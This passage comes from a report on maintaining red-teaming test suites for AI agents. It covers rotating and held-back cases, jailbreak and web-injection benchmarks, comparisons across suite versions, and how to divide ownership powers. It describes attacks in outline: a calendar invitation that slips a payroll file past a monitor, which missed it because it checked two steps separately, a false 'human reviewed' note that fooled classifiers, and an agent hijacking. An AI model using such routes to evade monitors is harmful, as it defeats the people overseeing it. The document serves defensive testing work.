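When a case leaves the rotating part, it either joins the core at the next yearly revision or goes into an archive that the team still runs occasionally. The team should run urgent attacks immediately instead of waiting for the next quarter, and can report the results separately until the next version of the suite. The planned quarterly competition rounds could supply some of the new cases, but the team can't depend on them.

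The held-back set becomes less secret with use. If one of its cases exposes a fault, the engineers need to see the attack to repair the fault, so the team has to move that case to another part of the suite and replace it. A model's provider may also log whatever customers send it, so each run could reveal the cases to the company that trains the next model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot to address this problem. With MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organisations, it is testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks in an environment designed to protect privacy.

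#### AILuminate's hidden prompts

MLCommons' AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, keeps some prompts hidden from the start. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test required, and MLCommons divided them into a practice test and a hidden official test. It publishes a tenth of the practice prompts as a demonstration and gives out the rest on request. Developers can practise with the same private grading system that the official test uses, but MLCommons runs the official test itself.

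This lets developers prepare without seeing the prompts used for scoring. But they could still fit a system to the test by learning to satisfy the grader.

AILuminate version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including reserves for replacing worn-out prompts. MLCommons (2026) reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmark quality. The median for the 26 benchmarks assessed was 5. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to degrade and is building a system to decide when to replace prompts.

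The system will look for prompts that no longer distinguish between models, prompts that nearly every model handles correctly, and prompts whose results have started to rise and fall together. It will draw on item response theory, which examiners use to judge the questions in standardised tests. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a system passes a case is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

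where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the case's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the case separates stronger systems from weaker ones. A single run provides information about *θ* in proportion to *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when half the attacks succeed. An equally sharp case with a 2% attack success rate provides only about 8% as much.

That is a good reason to remove the case from the rotating part but not from the core, where it still serves as a regression test.

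After each round of changes, MLCommons plans to recalculate how well the prompts cover the hazard categories, levels of difficulty and kinds of language. Contributors will then write prompts to fill any gaps. A team testing an agent can do the same with a table of tools and harms. If retiring three calendar cases leaves the calendar row empty, the next round of red-teaming should start there.

MLCommons also gets permission from AI providers before sending its prompts, because thousands of harmful requests would otherwise trigger the providers' abuse detection. A company that runs its suite through a provider's ordinary service should do the same, or it may lose its account just before a release.

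MLCommons was still building the first parts of this system in 2026, so there is no record yet of how well it works. AILuminate tests what chatbots write rather than what agents do, though MLCommons hopes to extend the system to agents.

### Producing new cases quickly

The rotating part of a test suite needs a steady supply of cases. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes JBDistill, a method for rebuilding a benchmark of jailbreak prompts with little human work. It starts with 200 harmful goals from an existing benchmark. Published attack programs turn each goal into many prompts, using four small open models as practice targets. The method then ranks the prompts by how many of the practice models they work against and keeps the best 500.

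On ten other models, the selected single-message prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a random choice from the same pool and 18.4% for the original benchmark. The models are old now, so the comparison matters more than the rates. However, choosing only the strongest prompts produced a set that covered 77.5% of the goals and clearly separated 71.1% of the pairs of models. Attacks that beat every model, or none, don't help compare them. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues instead chose the best prompts for each goal in turn, the success rate fell to 73.3%, but the set covered every goal and separated 84.4% of the pairs.

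To renew the benchmark, a team adds new models or attack programs and runs the process again. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the benchmark without any of the original prompts. The two versions ranked the ten models similarly, disagreeing on the order of four of the 45 possible pairs (a Kendall correlation of 0.822). This is encouraging for comparisons within one edition, but a 20% success rate on one edition may not be equivalent to 20% on the next.

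JBDistill's attacks are text prompts that use no tools, and its new editions start from known methods and fixed goals. It can therefore refresh the wording of a suite, but it won't reveal that attackers can reach the office assistant through calendar invitations. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues say it doesn't replace red-teaming.

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a suite for agents. It tests agents that search the web by adding one unreliable page to otherwise genuine results. Each of the 300 cases is a template with a user's question, a harmful outcome, instructions for writing the page and a checklist for grading. A language model writes the page when the test runs, so the page can have a current date.

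Dong and colleagues keep a new case only if a baseline agent produces the harmful outcome with the planted page and not without it. This removes attacks that could never work.

Teams can renew test cases in two ways. The first is to generate new cases against a stronger baseline agent. Cases that beat GPT-5-mini succeeded more often against other agents than cases that beat only a weaker model. The second is to give the planted page a newer date, which reduced its effect only slightly. This keeps an old case believable but doesn't add a new kind of attack.

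Their results also show why a team should check each category separately for saturation. Prompt injection never succeeded in these tests against a GPT-5 agent that could call the search tool, but the agent was still vulnerable to other risks, so replacing the whole suite would have discarded useful cases.

### Comparing results after the suite changes

In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said its standard test of requests for forbidden content no longer gave a useful signal because recent models were nearly perfect on it. OpenAI planned to stop publishing that test and report a harder one, Production Benchmarks, instead. It still used the replacement in its August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card. Anthropic has also added tests, including harder safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a new prompt-injection benchmark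 for Claude Sonnet 5 in June.

A harder test can make a better system look worse. Suppose the old office assistant fails 4% of the time on the old suite, and the new assistant fails 9% of the time on the new suite. A manager who saw only those two numbers would probably block the release. The team then runs the old assistant on the new suite:

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 4% | 12% |
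| New assistant | Not yet run | 9% |

The old assistant didn't change, so the rise in its failure rate from 4% to 12% means the new suite is harder. The new assistant's failure rate on the new suite is three points lower than the old one's, so the assistant has improved. The harder suite added eight points and the better assistant removed three, which accounts for the five-point rise that worried the manager.

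The team still has to rule out chance. With 400 runs of each version, the 95% interval for the change extends from an improvement of about seven points to a decline of about one. The team would need about 1,600 independent runs of each version to reliably detect a three-point improvement here.

The empty cell, the new assistant's failure rate on the old suite, also matters. If that rate is 7%, some old faults may have returned even though the assistant handles the new attacks better. The average on the new suite could hide this.

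According to Microsoft's guidance, an agent has suffered a security regression if it passed every scenario at deployment but fails new scenarios after a model update. This is a mistake, because the original agent might have failed the new scenarios too. The team can find out only by running them on both versions.

The way a team chooses new cases can also favour the new system. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says it built Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models didn't yet handle well. A later model might do better on these cases only because its weaknesses are different. It is fairer to have red-teamers spend equal time attacking the old and new versions, then test both on everything they find.

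The team should make this comparison before the provider updates or withdraws the old model, because the comparison requires a working copy of the old system. OpenAI, for instance, notes that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures at launch.

A test suite should get a new version number whenever its scored cases, graders or weights change, and the team should record the version with every result. Charts should have a separate line for each version and show the scores from both the old and new versions at the changeover. AWS recommends storing scenarios and results with their full history, which lets the team rerun an old version later.

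### When to retire a case

A long series of passes isn't enough reason to retire a case, because a useful regression test can also pass many times in a row. The team needs to check whether the case can still fail, for example by running the attack on a weak agent with the controls switched off, much as Dong and colleagues do when they filter new cases.

| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
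| The attack no longer works on a weak, unprotected agent | Repair the case, or retire it if nobody can |
| The company has removed the tool the attack needs | Archive the case, and restore it if the tool returns |
| Company policy now allows the forbidden action | Rewrite the pass rule, or retire the case |
| Another case detects every deliberate fault that this one detects | Keep whichever is cheaper to run |
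| The grader often can't decide | Ask a person to grade it |
| Every recent version passes, but the attack still works without controls | Keep it in the core or the archive |

MLCommons warns that cases that confuse the grader often test the most important boundaries. It plans to send them to qualified human reviewers rather than drop them.

If a team runs a test case 20 times before each of 12 releases a year, at $5 a run, the case costs $1,200 a year. Suppose the fault it detects would cost the company $50,000 if it returned, and no other test would detect it. The case is worth keeping if the fault has more than a 2.4% chance of returning each year. At three cents a run, the case costs about $7 a year, and almost any chance of the fault returning justifies keeping it.

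Nobody has published a good estimate of how often fixed faults return in agents. Few of the software flaws that Google counted came from undone patches, but faults may return more often in agents because changing the model can affect resistance to every old attack at once. A team should therefore hesitate to delete a test for a severe fault, especially before changing the model.

Keeping every case costs money. It also makes the suite larger, which means more false alarms and more environments and graders that somebody has to keep working.

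An archive is a reasonable compromise. The team keeps old cases in working order, runs all of them before changing the model, and runs a random 10% before each ordinary release. If a fault returns and would make 20 archived cases fail, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one. If the fault affects only one case, the chance is 10% per release, so it could easily go unnoticed for a year. Cases that test for the worst outcomes, such as a payroll leak, should therefore stay in the core.

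## Who should own the suite

Every rule about adding, rotating or retiring cases needs somebody with the authority to apply it. The owner is answerable for the suite but doesn't have to hold every power over it. There are eight powers, and giving them all to one team is usually a mistake:

| Power | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a test | If only the owner may add one, findings from support staff or outside testers get lost |
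| Change an expected result | Somebody turns a failure into a pass |
| Retire a test | An awkward case disappears the week before a release |
| See held-back cases | The builders repair those cases and leave the weakness |
| Run the suite | Somebody skips a run, or repeats it until the result looks good |
| Block a release | Without this power, a bad result is only advice |
| Accept a known failure | Somebody takes a risk with other people's data |
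| Pay for upkeep | A budget cut ends the suite without anyone deciding to retire a test |

Anybody should be able to propose a new test, because an extra test can't hide a weakness. Changing an expected result, retiring a case or accepting a failure can hide one, so the people who need the release shouldn't be able to do any of these alone.

Changes to expected results are the hardest to notice. Suppose somebody edits the calendar case so that files sent to "known business contacts" no longer count as leaks. If the supplier is a known contact, the case goes from failing to passing, and the number of cases in the suite stays the same.

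### Five possible owners

A good owner knows the system, doesn't depend on the people whose work the suite tests, can get faults repaired quickly, and will still be there in three years. None of the five obvious candidates does well on all four:

| Candidate | Knowledge of the system | Independence | Speed of repair | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that builds the control | Very good | Poor | Very good | Good while the product has a team |
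| A separate internal red team | Good | Fair | Good, if the builders cooperate | Depends on one company's budget |
| An outside evaluator | Depends on access | Good, if it has no other business with the company | Fair | Ends with the contract |
| A government institute | Depends on access | Good | Good, if the developer cooperates | Depends on politics |
| A shared industry body | Poor for any one company's set-up | Fair, since members may be the companies under test | Poor | Good, if many members pay |

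The builders can often repair a fault the same afternoon, and they know when renaming a tool has broken a test. Their weakness as owners comes more from blind spots and incentives than from dishonesty. An engineer who assumed that calendar changes stay inside the company is unlikely to write a test that questions the assumption. A failing test also delays the builders' own release, which gives them a reason to look for problems with the test.

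An internal red team doesn't share those assumptions or that deadline, and it can read the monitor's code without negotiating a contract. But it has the same employer, so an executive who wants the release can overrule it or cut its budget. A few people also can't know every language, industry and kind of attack.

Microsoft, which has a well-known internal red team, acknowledges the last problem. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. The first part of the programme funds 18 university labs on six continents. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), and NYU (2026) reports receiving the same amount. If the other 16 labs each received as much, the gifts totalled $450,000.

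The gifts have no conditions, so the labs can study whatever they like, including weaknesses that embarrass Microsoft, but they don't have to write test cases or keep them working. The second part is closer to what a suite needs. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can join its red-teaming where they know the language, region or type of attack. Both parts bring in outside knowledge, but as Microsoft describes them, neither part gives outsiders any power over its tests or releases.

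### Government institutes

The best evidence on what outsiders can find with deep access comes from CAISI and AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on sale. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

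AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and both institutes tested the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's account describe these repairs:

| Finding | Repair | Published repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent, combined with hijacking | OpenAI fixed them | Within one business day |
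| More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Changes to the product, to policy enforcement and to classifier training | None |
| A false note saying that a person had reviewed the content got past Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic patched the weakness | None |
| A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Anthropic redesigned the safeguards | None |

A repair within one business day is impressive, but it is a single case, and it included conventional software flaws, which engineers can often patch quickly. A redesign probably takes much longer. Both accounts come from the companies that made the repairs. NIST confirmed that CAISI did the work, but referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

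The access was much deeper than a customer's. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test one component at a time. Anthropic gave the institutes live classifier scores and a list of known weaknesses. OpenAI and AISI met about once a week, and Anthropic kept in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. An outside owner without similar access would probably take longer to find the same faults, and might blame the wrong control.

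However, the agreements are voluntary, and an institute can't repair a developer's product. The AI Security Institute says this work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. These purposes fit together well when the institute reports a flaw, but less well when it has to judge safeguards that it helped to improve.

The institutes' work might also be interrupted. CAISI has changed its name twice and, as the Associated Press reported, stopped publishing its research. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents attacked real targets. Neither institute could maintain a suite for every company with an office assistant. They may be more useful developing methods that others maintain. For example, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes an agreement under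 which Microsoft and NIST will develop shared testing frameworks, datasets and workflows.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

An independent evaluator can publish a conclusion that the developer dislikes. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it did not think an Anthropic risk report adequately supported its conclusion. It said the survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on developers for access and free model use, so a developer could still make the work very difficult by withdrawing them.

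In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both companies signed a White House accord later that month, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Both promises are voluntary, and the companies and evaluators still had to agree on the terms.

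The first disagreement was about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this wasn't accurate for all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October.

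One proposal would have stopped evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would help protect trade secrets, but an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by annoying it.

Money can affect independence too. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

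#### METR at Anthropic

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most generous so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove limited categories of information, such as customer data. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

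Even an evaluator with a lot of access may be unable to show its evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

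#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their terms:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
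| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers that one run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

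Several researchers said this fell well short of September's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also often gets to approve the members of the research teams. Thezvi welcomes the pilot but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

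These arrangements let outsiders inspect and, within limits, publish. OpenAI's assessors may leave within months. Outsiders on terms like these are better placed to audit a suite than to maintain one. Transluce's task is the closest model for such an audit. A company could ask its own evaluator to read retired cases, regrade a sample of passes and check whether anyone has changed a pass rule without a good reason.

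### Shared bodies and testing tools

A shared industry body can spread the cost of a suite among many companies and keep running it when one of them loses interest. It can also hide test cases from the companies it tests. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes MLCommons' pilot with Google DeepMind, in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The company that owns the office assistant would find it harder to hide held-back cases from its own engineers.

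But a shared body doesn't know which of a company's mailing lists forward to private addresses, and its members need time to agree on changes. They may also be the companies being tested, as in the antivirus industry. A shared body is therefore a good owner for general attacks that many companies can adapt, but not for tests of a single company's permissions. Its members also need a plan for replacing the maintainers, a change that Project Wycheproof survived.

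The tests and the software that runs them can have different owners. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo, a widely used tool for evaluating and red-teaming AI applications. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, according to its project page, which also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its users. OpenAI therefore owns a tool that people use to compare its models with its competitors'.

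Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the tool open source and to keep supporting many companies' models. Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 130,000 developers used it each month, so a biased change could affect many test results. Such a change would be hard to hide because the code is public, and the licence lets anyone copy the code and develop it separately. There is no sign that OpenAI has favoured its own models, but a company can protect itself by keeping its attacks and pass rules independent of the tool and checking some results with another one.

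Continuity has already been a problem with another OpenAI product. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down Evals, its hosted testing service, and recommended Promptfoo instead. In its guide, OpenAI explains how to recreate each evaluation by hand, warns that some scores may differ after the move, and advises users to check any recreated grader before relying on it. A team that had kept its cases as plain files, as the Core Rule Set project did, would have less to rebuild.

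### What the card industry and banks require

Both banks and businesses that handle payment cards already have rules about who may test their security and how often. PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry imposes through contracts, requires penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires regular testing. Firms that regulators select must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems.

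| | PCI DSS penetration tests | DORA's regular tests | DORA's threat-led tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every 12 months, and after any significant change | At least yearly for systems that support critical or important functions | At least every three years, unless the regulator sets another interval |
| Who may test | Qualified staff or outsiders | Staff or outsiders | Outsiders, or staff with the regulator's approval |
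| Independence | Testers must be organisationally independent | Testers must be independent; the firm must avoid conflicts of interest | Firms that use their own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test; the largest banks must always use outsiders |
| After a fault | Fix exploitable weaknesses and test again | Rank and fix the faults, and check the repairs | Send the regulator a summary of the findings and the plan for repairs |

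Under both sets of rules, independence depends on more than who employs the tester. An employee can do a PCI DSS penetration test if she is qualified and separate enough from the people who run the system. The office assistant's red team would probably qualify, but the monitor's builders would not.

DORA also requires a bank that uses its own staff for a threat-led test to get the threat intelligence, which describes the attackers to imitate, from outside. This stops the staff from choosing only attacks that they know the bank can handle. The company with the office assistant could similarly ask an outside specialist to choose the scenarios for its internal red team.

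The intervals are less useful because testing every year or every three years is too slow for an assistant whose model may change several times a year. PCI DSS's requirement to test after a significant change is the better precedent.

### Rules for AI developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that could pose "systemic risk". Both the signatory's own staff and qualified, independent outside evaluators must test these models.

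The code has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it looked early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic because there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms may also get no suitable applicants. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models to help find risks that appear in use.

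California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers of frontier models must publish how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to hire any.

Both sets of rules apply to developers of very capable models. They usually don't cover a company that builds an office assistant on someone else's model, so that company has to decide for itself who holds each power.

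### Dividing the powers for the office assistant

Suppose the company has a product team that builds the assistant and its monitor, and a three-person red team that reports to the head of security. The red-team lead is the suite's owner. The powers could be divided like this:

| Power | Who holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Add a test | Anybody may propose one; the red-team lead accepts it | A second person reviews it first |
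| Change an expected result | The red-team lead and a reviewer from outside both teams, together | They regrade saved runs of the previous version under the new rule |
| Retire a test | The same two people | Never while the company is deciding on a release |
| See held-back cases | The red team and the outside evaluator | Builders see a case once it has exposed a fault, and the red team replaces it |
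| Run the suite | An automated system, after each relevant change; builders may also run the open cases | The system logs every run, including those that somebody stopped |
| Block a release | The head of security, under limits set in advance | Only the chief executive may overrule, in writing |
| Accept a known failure | The manager answerable for the data at risk | Acceptance expires after 30 days |
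| Pay for upkeep | The company's central security budget | Two years at a time, with enough to train a deputy owner |

The builders still maintain the direct tests of the permission list beside its code, propose new cases and repair faults, but they can't dismiss a failure without somebody else's agreement. For payroll, the finance director decides whether to accept a known failure, because she would have to explain a leak to the staff. Once a year, an outside evaluator attacks the assistant and reads the log of changed and retired tests.

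This arrangement takes time, and the red team can be wrong. Builders who challenge a test are therefore entitled to an answer within two working days, and the reviewer who helps decide the challenge can't have written the test or the control.

### A dispute over a failing test

The company wants to release a new version of the assistant on Friday. On Tuesday, the calendar attack gets the payroll file past the monitor in nine of 300 runs. The previous version had none. The product manager asks the red-team lead to remove the test. He says the grader is faulty and the test is unrealistic because its script approves every request, while a real employee would refuse to share payroll data with a stranger.

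The test stays in the suite while the lead and the reviewer look into it. They run the attack with the monitor off, and it still works, so the test can still fail for the right reason. Then they read the nine transcripts. In three of them, the file went only to a colleague whose email address uses the company's second web domain, which the grader had wrongly counted as outside, so the builders were right about the grader. Sending payroll data to that colleague may also be a fault, but it needs its own test.

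The two reviewers correct the list of internal addresses and regrade the saved runs of both versions. The old version still has no failures, and the new one now has six in 300, or 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 4%.

The complaint about the approval script doesn't justify removing the test, because this case tests the monitor, not the employee. How often real employees refuse such requests matters for deciding whether to release the assistant, but the builders have no data on it, and an employee who approves 30 requests a day might well approve this one.

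Under the company's limits, one confirmed payroll leak is enough to hold the release, so the head of security holds it. The product manager then asks the finance director to accept the failure for 30 days. The director refuses, but agrees to a Friday release in which the assistant can't add attachments to meetings with outside guests. The red team runs direct tests, which take a few seconds, to check that the permission list enforces this restriction.

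The following week, the builders find the cause. The new model makes the calendar change in two steps, adding the guest and then the file, and the monitor checks each step separately. The builders change the monitor to check the finished meeting. It then passes 300 runs of the original case, along with variants withheld from the builders, and the company turns the feature back on. Removing the test on Tuesday would have exposed every employee to the fault.

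The log records the request, the evidence and the decision. If the owner always or never agrees with the builders, the outside evaluator should ask why.

### A company without a red team

A company of 12 people can't separate eight powers among different departments, but it can start by giving the assistant less to misuse. If the assistant can't send the messages it drafts or open the payroll folder, the company needs fewer tests, and most of them can check fixed permissions without running a model.

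The test suite needs an owner and a second person who can refuse changes to it. The owner may have to be the developer who built the assistant, since nobody else knows how it works. The second person could be an operations manager or an accountant, because the role doesn't involve writing attacks. She only has to ask why somebody wants to weaken or remove a test, and refuse if the reason is that the test keeps failing. Code-hosting services can enforce this by blocking any change to the test files until she approves it.

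A small company can then do the following:

1. Write down the five worst things the assistant could do, and create a few cases for each, with harmless twins.
2. Run them with an open-source tool. Keep the pass rules with the application's code, where changes to them are easy to see, and the attack text in a separate encrypted store.
3. Before choosing a model, ask its provider or the organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena for results on agent hijacking.
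4. Hire an outside tester for a few days before launch, and again after a major change such as a new payments tool.
5. Give a colleague the instructions and passwords, and have her run the suite once without help.

The contract with the outside tester matters as much as the number of days. It should require the tester to deliver each finding as a working test case, with the starting data and pass rule, and let the company keep and change it. If the tester delivered only a written report, a company without a red team would have to turn the findings into test cases itself, which is the hardest part. The tester can also withhold a few cases that the company's own developer can't see, and return to run them after the repairs.

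A small company that can't afford a tester could arrange with another small company to attack test copies of each other's assistants for a day, under a written agreement. They would probably miss subtle attacks, but each would bring a fresh view of the other's assumptions. The company should also tell customers who did the testing, because "our developer tested it" is a different claim from "an independent specialist tested it".
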